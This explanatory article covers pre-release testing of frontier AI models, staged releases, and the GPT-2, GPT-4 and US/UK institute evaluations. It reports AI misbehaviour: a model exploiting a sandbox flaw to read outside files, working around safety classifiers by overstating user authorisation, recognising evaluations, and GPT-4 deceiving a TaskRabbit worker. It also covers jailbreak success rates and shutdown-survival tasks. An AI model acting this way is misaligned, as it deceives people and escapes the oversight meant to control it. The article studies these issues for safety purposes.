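# Testing AI models before release: who sees the results and who decides

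## Testing before release, the people who authorise it, and the stages of a release

Pre-deployment testing is the examination of an AI model before its developer releases it outside the company. Testers measure what the model can do, try to defeat its safeguards against misuse, and watch how it behaves when it works on its own. The practice matters most for frontier models, the general-purpose models that match or exceed the most capable existing models, because a new one may have abilities that no earlier model had. It might find unknown flaws in well-protected software, or guide a novice through difficult laboratory work. Developers run most of the tests, but outside specialists and government bodies, such as the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), also run some.

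The tests inform the decision about whether to release a model. The release authority is the person, committee or public body that can permit or stop the release. A model can be released in stages, with access widening, for example, from trusted partners to paying customers to everyone.

### From training to a release candidate

A language model starts with pretraining, in which the developer adjusts the model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output) until it predicts text well. Post-training then turns it into an assistant that follows instructions but declines some. Testing begins before training ends. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two forms of one model, describes how staff routinely test several snapshots (copies of the model saved during training). They then base their judgement of the risk on the version they intend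 to release and the trend leading up to it.

They also test a "helpful-only" version, which has no safeguards, because a model that has learned to decline dangerous questions will score badly on a test of them, regardless of what it knows. Getting a model to show its full ability, through prompts, tools or extra training, is called elicitation. To limit refusals, Anthropic used an earlier helpful-only snapshot for several of the biology scores it reports, but even that version occasionally refused.

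### What each kind of test yields

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do. Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 two long virology tasks, and the model scored 0.81 and 0.87. Anthropic regards any score above 0.80 on these tasks as notable. The model also scored 0.58 on a set of virology questions with images, on which human experts had averaged 0.22. Whether the model can stand in for a specialist is harder to measure. To test this, Anthropic paired five biologists with people skilled in using language models and gave them 16 hours to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. Graders could not reliably tell the generalists' plans from the specialists'.

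Developers compare such results with a capability threshold, a level of ability at which their policy calls for stronger precautions. Anthropic has two for biological and chemical weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it could significantly help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon, and the upper one if it could replace the rare experts needed to make a novel weapon. Anthropic treated Mythos 5.1 as having reached the lower threshold but judged that it had not reached the upper one, citing the model's weak original ideas and mistakes that only an expert would catch.

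Safeguard tests measure how hard it is to get past a model's protections, which come in layers. The first is the model's own training to refuse, followed by classifiers (separate programs that screen requests and answers) and then checks on who holds the account. A technique that gets past these protections is called a jailbreak. A universal jailbreak unblocks a whole class of harmful behaviour, while a narrow one unblocks a specific behaviour. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, reports that its model GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of hacking jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

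The jailbreak tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) leave out the classifiers that protect the public product, so they measure only one layer of protection. Attackers can also keep trying, and a model with a 99% chance of withstanding each independent attempt has only about a 37% chance of withstanding 100 in a row. OpenAI therefore runs a second test, which the model passes only if it withstands every attempt in a series.

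Red-teaming, the deliberate attempt to make a model behave harmfully or to defeat its safeguards, serves several of these purposes. Anthropic's biology experts used it to find out how much help a determined person could get from Mythos 5.1, and gave the model a median score of 2 on a scale from 0 to 4. OpenAI uses it to find jailbreaks, partly with other AI models as the attackers. Half the prompts in its fixed jailbreak tests came from an attacker that it had kept out of training, so that Astra could not do well merely by having practised against it. A successful attack gives the developer a specific failure to fix. An unsuccessful search is harder to interpret, because the result depends on how skilled the searchers were and how long they had. Anthropic reports a result of this kind for Fable 5.1, writing that it has "not found evidence of a critical severity jailbreak".

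Testers also examine the model's own conduct, because models now work as agents, running code and operating computers for long stretches, and can do damage that no user asked for. During outside testing of Mythos 5.1, a partner saw the model exploit a flaw in its sandbox, the sealed environment meant to contain it, and read files outside. Anthropic rated the incident low in severity. OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 of its own staff's coding tasks and found that Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol.

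One weakness of conduct tests is that a model may recognise them. Anthropic checked its audit transcripts for signs that the model thought it was being tested and let that affect its behaviour. It found such signs in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 35% for its predecessor, Mythos 5.1. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) argues that the figure is hard to interpret because Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour. Without that estimate, readers cannot tell how much of the good conduct would continue outside the test.

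### The stages of a release

Some failures are too rare to show up in any test of practical size, so a developer discovers them only when people use the model for real work. This is one argument for releasing a model in stages. The table lists the usual stages, though a developer can skip some or run several at once.

| Stage | Who can use the model | What the developer learns | Can the developer undo it? |
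|---|---|---|---|
| Use inside the company | Staff, and the agents they run | How the model behaves on long, real tasks under close watch | Yes, by pausing work or cutting access |
| Trusted partners | Vetted organisations, often ones that defend computer systems | What specialists can do with looser safeguards | Access, yes; partners keep what they have made |
| Limited customers | A restricted group of customers | How safeguards cope with ordinary work, including false alarms | Access, yes; customers keep their results |
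| General access | Anyone who signs up | Rare failures, and the methods of determined attackers | Access, yes; harm already done remains |
| Published weights | Anyone who downloads the file | What outsiders choose to report | No |

Internal use has become a stage with its own safeguards. OpenAI judged that Astra had reached the Critical level for hacking in its Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets its thresholds. At that level, a model with the right tools can find and exploit unknown flaws across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI had already tightened its controls on training and testing after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security evaluation in July 2026. For Astra, it added tests of the model's conduct (alignment tests) that could block internal use, and a period of restricted use before staff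 could widely use the model as a coding agent. Monitors alerted people who could halt the work. OpenAI later built its monitoring of outside customers on this internal system. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) likewise covers a review held before internal deployment.

This stage can also reveal rare behaviour. Anthropic's internal monitoring caught Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. Anthropic puts such cases at fewer than 0.01% of the completions it monitored, so a test of a thousand runs would most likely have missed them.

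The middle stages can run at the same time. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 to everyone with strict safeguards in biology and hacking, and limited direct access to Mythos 5.1, which has the same weights and looser safeguards, to vetted individuals and organisations. Large customers got an intermediate option, a product that uses Mythos 5.1 to scan their code for flaws and suggest repairs for a person to review. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same division for the next version, in which all users can have Fable and organisations apply for Mythos.

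The first four stages are reversible because the model stays on computers the developer controls. Users send requests and get answers back, and the developer can tighten a classifier overnight or switch the model off. Publishing the weights ends that control. Anyone with a copy can run the model privately, without the developer's classifiers and account checks, and train it to stop refusing requests. Taking down the download page doesn't remove the copies people already have. Theft would have much the same effect as publication, which is why Anthropic lists security against the theft of weights among its protections against biological misuse.

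### How a test result changes a release

Suppose a developer has a new model, Heron. Under the developer's policy, any model that scores above 0.80 on a set of virology tasks needs safeguards that can withstand an expert red team for a week. Heron scores 0.86, so it needs these safeguards. On the second day of testing, the red team finds a universal jailbreak that gets Heron to answer nearly every question it should refuse.

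The developer could manage either result alone, because a jailbreak is merely embarrassing if the model knows little virology, and a model that knows a lot could be sold if its safeguards were sound. Faced with both, the developer might still release Heron, arguing that models already on the market give as much help. It might add safeguards, such as a classifier trained to spot the jailbreak, and then it should let the red team look for another jailbreak, since blocking the first proves little. It might limit access to laboratories it has vetted, relying on knowing its users instead of on the failed safeguard. It might delay the release, which helps only if someone uses the time to fix the problem. Or it might not release Heron at all. Publishing the weights would be the worst choice, because the developer could not fix copies that others had already downloaded.

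Real decisions follow the thresholds less closely than Heron's policy suggests. Mythos 5.1 fell short of Anthropic's upper biology threshold, but the company restricted its help with dual-use biology anyway. Another test measured whether the model could run an online influence campaign, and the helpful-only version scored within the range that Anthropic associates with a threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called that result inconclusive because the test appeared to have become so easy that it no longer distinguished between strong models, and because its targets were simulated people. Those are reasonable grounds for doubting the test, but they leave the company that wants to release the model to decide what the score means.

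The AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, raises this point about the next model's assessment, arguing that Anthropic gathers a great deal of data but then makes threshold decisions that are "a function of vibes", without saying what higher number would have changed the answer. Mowshowitz agrees with the biology decision itself and thinks that most such decisions turn out well. The objection still has force, because outsiders cannot check a judgement against a threshold that nobody has set. But fixed thresholds can also be flawed. Anthropic plans to retire one of its DNA-design tests because it doubts that a good score means the designs would work in a laboratory, and a rule based on that score would have had the same flaw.

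### Testing, receiving results, deciding and stopping

Heron's developer ran the tests, read the results and decided on release. In practice, different parties can do these things, so it helps to distinguish who tests the model, who receives the results, who decides on release, and who can stop or reverse it.

The biosecurity group SecureBio tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra before its release and gives the dates in its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). The group got access on 26 October 2026 and sent preliminary findings four days later. With the classifiers off, the model had refused only 2.1% of requests for help evading the screening of DNA orders, whereas earlier pre-release models had refused all of them. Versions with the full public safeguards had refused such requests throughout. OpenAI supplied an updated variant, which refused every request. SecureBio delivered its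 final report on 13 November, OpenAI released the model on 17 November, and SecureBio published its account on 2 December.

SecureBio's findings led OpenAI to change a model, but OpenAI made the decision, and SecureBio had no evident power to block the release. If OpenAI had ignored the findings, SecureBio could have objected privately or, as far as its terms of access allowed, publicly. The outside evaluators whose input Anthropic says contributes to its "launch decision-making" are in much the same position. Those who supply or receive test results can try to persuade the developer, whereas a party with a veto can prevent the release even if the developer disagrees.

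Some vetoes block a release until the holder approves it, while others let it go ahead unless the holder intervenes. A public body that only has the power to intervene must get the test results early enough to understand them and act before the release. If the results arrive on the day of release, the body can only try to reverse it, and how much it can reverse depends on the stage of the release. A developer can carry out an order to withdraw a model while it runs the model on its own computers, but nobody can once the weights are public.

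### The system card

The public usually learns the test results from the system card, a document in which the developer publishes them along with its safety reasoning. The card comes out with the model, after the developer has decided to release it. Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 runs to more than 200 pages and covers seven areas: the catastrophic risks in Anthropic's safety policy, hacking, responses to harmful requests, safety as an agent, alignment, the model's welfare, and general capabilities. It identifies the version of the model used in each test, which matters because a score for Mythos describes the underlying ability, while a score for Fable describes what the public can access.

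OpenAI's system cards follow a similar plan. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate sections on the tests for OpenAI's High and Critical levels of biological ability, and another on use inside the company. The GPT-6 Astra card includes alignment evaluations by UK AISI and by Apollo Research, an outside safety laboratory. Anthropic also periodically publishes a risk report covering all its models, and uses each system card to explain how the new model changes that assessment.

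A card lets outsiders argue with a developer's reasoning, as Mowshowitz and cheema do, whereas the US government has not published the testing framework under its executive order of June 2026. But the developer writes the card, chooses most of the tests and can make mistakes. Six days after releasing Astra, OpenAI expanded the card's account of the limits of its alignment tests, adding that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings. Thirteen days after that, it corrected Astra's scores on a set of health tests because it had run them with the wrong configuration.

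## GPT-2 and GPT-4: the developer decides alone

OpenAI first released a model in stages in 2019, with GPT-2, which continued whatever text a user gave it. The company did not yet have capability thresholds or government testers to consider, and it alone decided who could have the model and when. OpenAI still had the final say when it launched GPT-4 in 2023, though by then it had asked dozens of outsiders to test the model and had set up a review board with Microsoft, which had invested billions of dollars in the company.

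### GPT-2: four sizes in nine months

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but published only the smallest of its four versions, without the training data. It withheld the largest because it feared that people would use it to produce fake news, impersonate others in email or flood social media with abuse. It released the other three over the next nine months.

| Release in 2019 | Parameters | What OpenAI published or arranged with it |
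|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | A paper describing the whole family of models |
| May | 355 million | Samples of the larger models' writing, and a first tool for detecting such text |
| August | 774 million | A legal agreement for sharing unreleased models, and partnerships with four research organisations |
| November | 1.5 billion | A stronger detection tool and the final report |

OpenAI released the versions of GPT-2 one at a time, starting with the weakest, and made each available to everyone. Because it published the weights each time, it could stop releasing stronger versions but could not withdraw those already out.

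*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) describes the plan as an attempt to gain time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt. OpenAI used the time to let the four partners study the full model before its release. Cornell University examined how readily people believed its writing, and the Middlebury Institute's terrorism research centre looked at how extremists might use it. The University of Oregon tested it for bias, and the University of Texas at Austin studied whether retraining it on a specialised subject made its text harder to detect.

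Some of the results were worrying. In one early Cornell experiment, 72% of readers in one group judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. A person had picked out the better GPT-2 samples, as a propagandist would. The Middlebury researchers retrained GPT-2 and got it to produce propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism.

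Detection also fell short. OpenAI estimated in August that a working detector would need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate, but its best tool in November caught about 95% of the largest model's text. The gap is larger than it looks, because a detector that wrongly flags one human-written post in twenty would flag 50,000 in every million, while one that wrongly flags one in a thousand would flag 1,000. OpenAI acknowledged that its tool was not good enough to use alone, but it had never made the release conditional on reliable detection.

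A comparison between model sizes tipped the decision. Cornell asked people to rate the credibility of each model's text out of ten, and the 1.5-billion-parameter version scored 6.91, barely above the 6.72 of the version already public. OpenAI wrote that this small difference made it more inclined to release the largest model. The reasoning is sound as far as it goes, but in any release in steps, a developer that compares each version only with the one before can overlook a large total increase. The 355-million-parameter version had scored 6.07, so most of the increase in credibility had come with the August release.

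OpenAI also looked for actual misuse and reported in November that it had "seen no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had found people discussing how GPT-2 could help with spam and phishing, but no code or instructions for this and no cases of anyone doing it. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), the company's final report, attributes much of the early discussion among would-be misusers to press coverage of GPT-2's announcement. OpenAI admitted that it could monitor only the places it knew about, and the largest model had been public for less than a day, so the finding is weaker than it sounds.

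Some critics at the time thought OpenAI had exaggerated the danger. Others objected that withholding a model stopped independent researchers from checking the claims about it. Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, was less critical. His institute had released its own text generator, Grover, in stages, and he told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the gradual process but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". The Decoder later cited GPT-2 as an example of safety fears working as marketing, and noted that two students had matched the model's performance within months.

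OpenAI had expected others to copy GPT-2, and by August it had spoken with more than five groups that had done so. It defended the delay by saying that it still gave people time to prepare and that the field needed practice. Jack Clark, its policy director, told MIT Technology Review that researchers would one day need historical examples of how to handle high-stakes work, and that OpenAI was creating some. This argument supports practising a staged release more than it supports the claim that GPT-2 was dangerous. OpenAI kept to its schedule in the autumn, even after other developers had released larger models, because it wanted to complete one full test of the process.

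GPT-2's writing now looks weak, and the particular fear about it looks mistaken in hindsight. The more lasting change is in what developers release. OpenAI offered its next model, GPT-3, through an online service in 2020 instead of publishing the weights, and so kept control of it. Developers who did publish weights could still lose control of a staged release. In 2022 Stability AI first offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, as a hosted service and planned to release the weights later, but they leaked after 12 days. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), which recounts the leak, notes that serious research on a model's social effects usually takes weeks or months, and sometimes years. Most of Cornell's and Middlebury's work on GPT-2 could not have been done in 12 days.

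### GPT-4: seven months of testing

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and launched it about seven months later, on 14 March 2023. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* (2023), more than 50 outside experts tried to make the model misbehave during that time. They came from fields such as cybersecurity, chemistry, nuclear risk, law and healthcare, and tested early versions first, then versions with some safeguards.

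The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit group, tested whether GPT-4 could survive on its own by copying itself to new computers and acquiring money and other resources. ARC connected the model to a program that let it run code, reason in steps and hand tasks to copies of itself. It then tested the model on parts of the problem, such as planning a phishing attack on a particular person, installing a language model on a new server, hiding its traces, and hiring people online for small jobs. In the best-known episode, the model got a TaskRabbit worker to help with a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep out bots, by falsely claiming to have poor eyesight.

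ARC found the model ineffective at the whole task. But it had tested only early versions, and OpenAI had not let it fine-tune them, meaning train them further on the task. The version that OpenAI launched could handle longer texts and solved some problems better, and both improvements are relevant to survival. OpenAI acknowledged in the system card that ARC would need to test the final model, and fine-tune it, before anyone could reach a reliable judgement. OpenAI launched GPT-4 without that second round, so ARC's finding applied only to versions that the public never used.

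The experts influenced how GPT-4 behaved. OpenAI used their findings to collect more training data, for instance to make the model refuse requests for help with synthesising dangerous chemicals. They had much less influence over whether and when to launch it. OpenAI had also recruited forecasters to estimate how the launch might intensify competition between AI developers. The forecasters predicted that waiting another six months would reduce that effect, but OpenAI did not wait. The system card says that taking part in the red-teaming did not mean endorsing the company's release plans.

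Nathan Labenz, one of the red-teamers, recalls in *Did I get Sam Altman fired from OpenAI?* that OpenAI's board of directors had not tried GPT-4 before its early release and did not know how easily users could jailbreak it. This is one participant's recollection, but it fits what former directors have since told a court about the information they received. The directors controlled the company and could dismiss its chief executive, Sam Altman, but on Labenz's account they knew too little about GPT-4 to judge it before he began selling it.

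OpenAI also chose the testers and set the terms of their access. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* had warned in 2021 that auditors in a staged release might fear losing access if they shared unflattering results, and it proposed that a neutral board decide who gets early access. No such board existed for GPT-4, and no law required the testing. The closest thing to official American guidance was a voluntary framework for managing AI risks, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology published in January 2023, five months after GPT-4 finished training. The Federation of American Scientists' *How Do OpenAI's Efforts To Make GPT-4 "Safer" Stack Up* judged OpenAI's testing against that framework, but only after the launch.

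Outside testers can now get versions closer to the finished product, as SecureBio did with GPT-6.2 Astra. Neither CAISI nor UK AISI existed when GPT-4 came out.

### The Deployment Safety Board

OpenAI and Microsoft did have one body that was supposed to review models before release, their joint Deployment Safety Board. Microsoft dates the board's processes to 2021 in a 2023 statement on its safety policies for the British government. The two companies set capability thresholds, and a model that reached one needed a review before its first release or before it went into another product. The review included finding out what the model could do. Microsoft cited GPT-4 as a model that had been through the process and presented the board as evidence that the companies had acted well ahead of regulation.

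By then Microsoft had already tested a version of GPT-4 on Bing users in India, in 2022, without the board's prior approval. This is no longer in serious dispute, although it took a long time to establish. In February 2023 Microsoft released a Bing chatbot that used GPT-4, and it alarmed people by declaring its love for a *New York Times* columnist and saying that it wanted to escape. Fortune (2023) found that users in India seemed to have used the same chatbot months earlier. Microsoft told Semafor that it had been testing a chat feature in India since late 2020, "based on earlier models", a description that left out GPT-4.

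The accusation about the safety board became public in June 2024, when Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said that some employees believed Microsoft had put a new version of GPT-4 into Bing without proper testing. Microsoft denied this, according to Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, but later reversed itself and confirmed the Indian test, according to Madhyamam Online's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*. The same article summarises a *New Yorker* investigation from April 2026, which reported that OpenAI had advised against the test and Microsoft had gone ahead. The advice is less well established than the test, but it resembles a warning reported earlier by the *Wall Street Journal*. According to Digital Trends' *Microsoft may have ignored warnings about Bing Chat's unhinged responses*, the *Journal* reported that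 OpenAI had warned Microsoft about "inaccurate or bizarre" answers if it put an early GPT-4 into Bing.

Nobody has shown that the test in India hurt anyone. Rosie Campbell, a former member of OpenAI's team for preparing for more advanced AI, testified about it in May 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* reports that Campbell did not think the model had posed a huge risk, but wanted the company to set strong precedents while the stakes were low. That seems right. Microsoft had both the model and Bing, so its staff could connect the two without asking the board. A rule that OpenAI would hand over a model only after the board had approved its use would have been much harder to ignore.

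OpenAI's directors, who were supposed to oversee the company, did not hear about the test in India from Altman. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which draws on a book by the journalist Keach Hagey, also reports that in the winter of 2022 Altman told them the safety board had approved three contentious enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned that it had approved only one. That claim rests on insiders' accounts. Another former director, Tasha McCauley, testified that the directors did not trust the information they were getting, and TechCrunch reports that Altman had not told them about the decision to launch ChatGPT either. The directors dismissed Altman in November 2023, partly over the test in India, but he returned within days.

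The other dispute concerns GPT-4 Turbo, a later version OpenAI announced that same month. Mira Murati, then the company's chief technology officer, testified in a video deposition that Altman had told her the legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the safety board. Asked whether he had been telling the truth, she answered "No". Peters (2026) reports in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words* that Murati checked with Jason Kwon, a senior executive who had joined as general counsel, and found that his account differed from Altman's. She then made sure the model went through the board. McCauley also accused Altman of misstating the legal position, and in her testimony, as SarkariForms published it, she identified the model as GPT-4 Turbo.

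Musk's lawyer went further and contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo with no safety review. According to Piedmont Exedra, he asked a paid expert on non-profit governance to assume this was true, so the expert's disapproval is not evidence that it happened. The claim also conflicts with Murati's testimony that the model went through the board, if she and the lawyer meant the same model. The trial did not resolve the matter. KTVU's *Live updates* reported that the jury sided with OpenAI and the judge dismissed Musk's claims, but those claims concerned whether OpenAI had betrayed its founding mission, not what Altman had told Murati.

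If Murati's account is right, the board reviewed the model because she doubted what her chief executive had told her and asked someone else. OpenAI has since created other committees to decide on releases. McCauley, however, told the court that the failures inside OpenAI were a reason for stronger government regulation, because leaving such decisions to one chief executive was "very suboptimal" when the public good was at stake.

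## The US and UK institutes' tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1

By late 2024, the US and UK governments had staff who could test a model before its developer released it. The US AI Safety Institute (US AISI, which became CAISI in June 2025) and UK AISI jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released on 22 October 2024, and OpenAI's o1, released on 5 December. Their two technical reports are detailed enough to show how such a test works from start to finish. The institutes gave each company their findings before the launch, but the company decided whether to launch.

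### How the institutes obtained the models

In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI had each signed a memorandum of understanding with US AISI, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Under the terms in NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would receive major new models before and after their public release. It also planned to work closely with UK AISI to suggest safety improvements to the two companies. The memoranda were not legally binding, as Jackson (2024) pointed out in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, so a company that withheld a model would have broken its promise without breaching a contract.

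Britain's access grew out of a testing agreement at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit on AI safety. UK AISI later described "real engagement" from the leading companies. It also made Inspect, its software for running tests, free to use, and US AISI used it for its hacking tests.

The institutes sent prompts to each model and collected its answers, much as a paying customer's software would. The o1 they tested was an early version without all the safeguards that OpenAI planned for the public one. For Sonnet, US AISI also had a helpful-only version, which it used to grade answers because an ordinary model might refuse to grade the worst ones. The institutes said their access was "limited" in time but did not say how many days they had.

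### Running the tests

In their report on Sonnet, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) describe a four-step procedure. Staff first ran the tests on a practice set of tasks and checked the results for faults that might be limiting the model's performance. They then fixed the prompts and the software around the model, and ran the full set. Finally, they reviewed the results, corrected a few remaining bugs and wrote up their findings. With o1, some faults remained after the first full run, so staff went back to the practice tasks and then ran everything again.

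Many of the tests treated the model as an agent. A program sent the model a description of the task, a list of tools and a record of everything it had done so far. The model replied with its next action, such as a command to type. The program carried out the command on a sealed virtual computer, added the output to the record and sent the updated record back. This continued until the model finished the task or ran out of steps. The limit in the American hacking tests was 100 messages. The tools included a command line, Python and, for hacking, a program that takes compiled software apart.

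The staff put much of their effort into elicitation, because a clumsy set-up makes a model look weaker than it is. UK AISI found that its Python tool was timing out and that its prompts did not reliably include the name of the target machine. Fixing both faults raised the scores. The early o1 had trouble calling tools and formatting its answers, so the institutes added simple ways for it to recover from errors. In the o1 report, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) warned that a version better suited to using tools might have done better on many tests. On tasks in which some tools were deliberately faulty, o1 succeeded in 24% of attempts, against 73% for o1-preview, an earlier and generally weaker model, which suggests that the effect could be large.

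UK AISI also measured how much human help Sonnet needed on tasks it failed alone. In a task with three security flaws to exploit, Sonnet consistently found two, but hints did not get it past the third, which involved cryptography. In another, testers gave it the correct strategy and an outline of the code, and it still could not write a working attack. These results are more informative than a score of zero because they show that the model was not just one small hint away from success.

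Even so, the institutes spent far less on each task than a human expert would have cost, and users have months to find better prompts. Success in such a test shows that the model can do the task, but a model might fail just because the testers had too little time.

To judge what a release would add, the institutes ran the same tests on models that people could already use. They compared the new Sonnet with its predecessor from June 2024, o1-preview and OpenAI's GPT-4o, and then compared o1 with all four. Like OpenAI's comparisons of GPT-2's sizes, this method can miss a gradual build-up. The comparisons were also biased toward Sonnet because the institutes had tuned their agents mainly for its two versions. This made the institutes more likely to notice an advance in Sonnet, but also more likely to exaggerate it.

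### Results in hacking, software and biology

The table gives the main scores from the two reports. A hacking score is the share of tasks the model solved at least once in ten attempts. An AI research score runs from 0%, for the model or program the agent started with, to 100%, for the best human result.

| Test | New Sonnet | Best comparison model | o1 | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
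| US hacking challenges (40 tasks) | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| UK hacking tasks, non-expert level | 90% | 82% | 79% | 90% |
| UK hacking tasks, apprentice level | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
| US AI-research tasks | 57% | 46% | 48% | 49% |
| UK software engineering | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| UK general reasoning | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

Two of these figures differ from the reports' summaries. The o1 report's summary gives 46% for o1 on the apprentice tasks, but the report's detailed results give 36%, as does NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*. The Sonnet report's summary gives 48% for the best comparison model in AI research, but the report's detailed results give 46%.

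The hacking tests were "capture the flag" challenges, in which the model must break into a system to find a hidden string of characters. US AISI used 40 public challenges from competitions for professionals. UK AISI used 47 tasks and had kept 32 of them private so that no model could have seen the answers in training. Its experts rated each task by the skill required. In the Sonnet test, 29 tasks needed the skill of a technical person with no security training, and 14 needed that of an apprentice with one to three years' experience.

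The clearest advance was in cryptography. o1 solved every American challenge that any other model had solved, plus three cryptographic ones that no other model could. It solved one of the three in all ten attempts, another in three of ten and the last in one of ten. But neither o1 nor Sonnet solved any of the 16 challenges that had taken the fastest human team more than 75 minutes. For the o1 test, specialists from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency read the transcripts and advised US AISI on how realistic the challenges were. Access to such specialists is one advantage that government testers have over most private ones.

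In AI research, the agents had to improve a machine-learning model or make a program run faster. The new Sonnet scored 57% and its June predecessor 46%, but the institutes found no statistically significant difference between them. In its December tests, US AISI ran the same two models again on nearly the same tasks, with different limits on time and messages, and their scores fell to 49% and 30%. Neither model had changed, so the set-up and chance must account for the drops, which is further reason to treat the scores with caution.

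US AISI tested the models on biology with five sets of multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory research, such as interpreting DNA sequences, planning how to clone genes and finding mistakes in a protocol. Sonnet did worse than human experts on three sets and about as well as them on reading tables. When given software for handling DNA, it did slightly better than the experts on 600 questions about DNA and protein sequences. o1 came close to the experts on those questions and matched them on 33 cloning questions when US AISI asked each question 20 times and took the most common answer.

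The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, saw "significant shortcomings" in Sonnet's biology and safeguard results and thought they raised alarming questions about the state of AI safety. Its *Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails* is right that access to tools changed the results, but the biology scores support a narrower conclusion. The questions covered ordinary research, not weapons, and were multiple choice, which makes guessing easier. US AISI used o1 to check the effect of this format by rewriting five groups of 40 questions so that the model had to produce its own answers, and scores generally fell. Strict marking caused some of the fall, because many wrong answers were off by one. For example, o1 gave a length of 380 when the answer key had 379.

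### Sonnet's safeguards

The institutes tested Sonnet's safeguards but not o1's, and these tests produced their most worrying results. UK AISI started with a jailbreak it had built for the June version, without adapting it. On a public set of harmful requests, the new model complied 78% of the time on a single attempt, and it complied with 98% of the requests at least once in five attempts. The jailbreak did not noticeably reduce the model's ability, as its score on a set of hard science questions fell only from 60.6% to 60.1%.

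Sonnet was also vulnerable when acting as an agent. UK AISI asked it to carry out harmful tasks with simulated tools, such as a fake search engine, and a simple template raised its compliance from 13% to 84%. UK AISI concluded that the safeguards would not reliably stop a determined person.

US AISI tried four attacks, most of them public, and used the helpful-only Sonnet to score the answers from 1 (useless) to 5 (expert). Without an attack, 98% of answers scored 1. With any of the four, at least half scored 4 or more. In a check of 50 sample answers, Sonnet's scores matched those of US AISI's staff exactly on 32 and were within one point on 47. That is accurate enough to establish that the attacks worked, but not to rank attacks with similar results.

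All these scores are now out of date. UK AISI's hacking scale went up to the skill of a well-resourced state, but in 2024 it had only a handful of tasks above apprentice level and none at the two state levels. A test made up mostly of apprentice-level tasks could not distinguish GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI placed at its Critical level for hacking, from a much weaker model. UK AISI now also tests alignment, as it did with Astra.

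### What a success rate can tell a developer

A score based on 40 tasks is only an estimate. The institutes reported o1's 45% on the American hacking challenges with a standard error of 8 percentage points. This measures how far the score would typically move if they had drawn a different 40 challenges of the same kind. The calculation for a simple share of tasks solved is:

√(0.45 × 0.55 ÷ 39) ≈ 0.08

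Two standard errors either side of o1's score give a rough 95% range of 29% to 61%, and the best comparison model's 35% falls well inside it. But every model faced the same challenges, and o1 solved all those the others solved plus some they did not, which is more informative than the overlap. The standard error also doesn't account for the effect of a better or worse agent set-up, which the AI-research scores show can be large.

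When a test has few tasks, one success can change the score a lot. The new Sonnet scored 36% on the British apprentice tasks in November (five of 14) and 46% in December (six of 13).

The number of attempts matters as much as the number of tasks. If a model succeeds at a harmful task in 10% of single attempts, the chance that it fails ten independent attempts in a row is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so it succeeds at least once about 65% of the time. A developer that considers only the 10% rate will underestimate what a patient user can do. Out of a million people, about 100,000 would succeed with one attempt each, and about 650,000 with ten.

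Repeated attempts matter most when the user can recognise a success. A hacker knows when an attack has worked, which is why the institutes allowed ten attempts at hacking tasks, but a novice with ten laboratory protocols may not know which one is right. The developer can also spot repeated attempts and close the account, unless it has published the model's weights.

Real attempts are rarely as independent as the formula assumes. In one British task, the model had to write a program that would keep working after the agent had been shut down, while an adversary tried to stop it. o1 succeeded in 11% of single attempts across 28 versions of the task. The formula predicts that it would solve 69% of the versions within ten attempts, but it solved 57%. The gap was much larger in the American hacking challenges. Sonnet succeeded in 26.5% of single attempts, so the formula predicts that it would solve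 about 95% of the challenges within ten, but it solved 32.5%. The 26.5% was an average over eight challenges that Sonnet solved every time, five that it solved sometimes and 27 that it never solved.

If the model fails all 60 independent attempts, its true success rate could still be well above zero. If the rate is p, the chance of 60 failures in a row is (1 − p)⁶⁰. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives about 4.9%. Statisticians call this a 95% upper bound, because a model with a higher rate would have less than a 5% chance of failing all 60 attempts. A quick approximation is 3 divided by the number of attempts, which gives 5% here.

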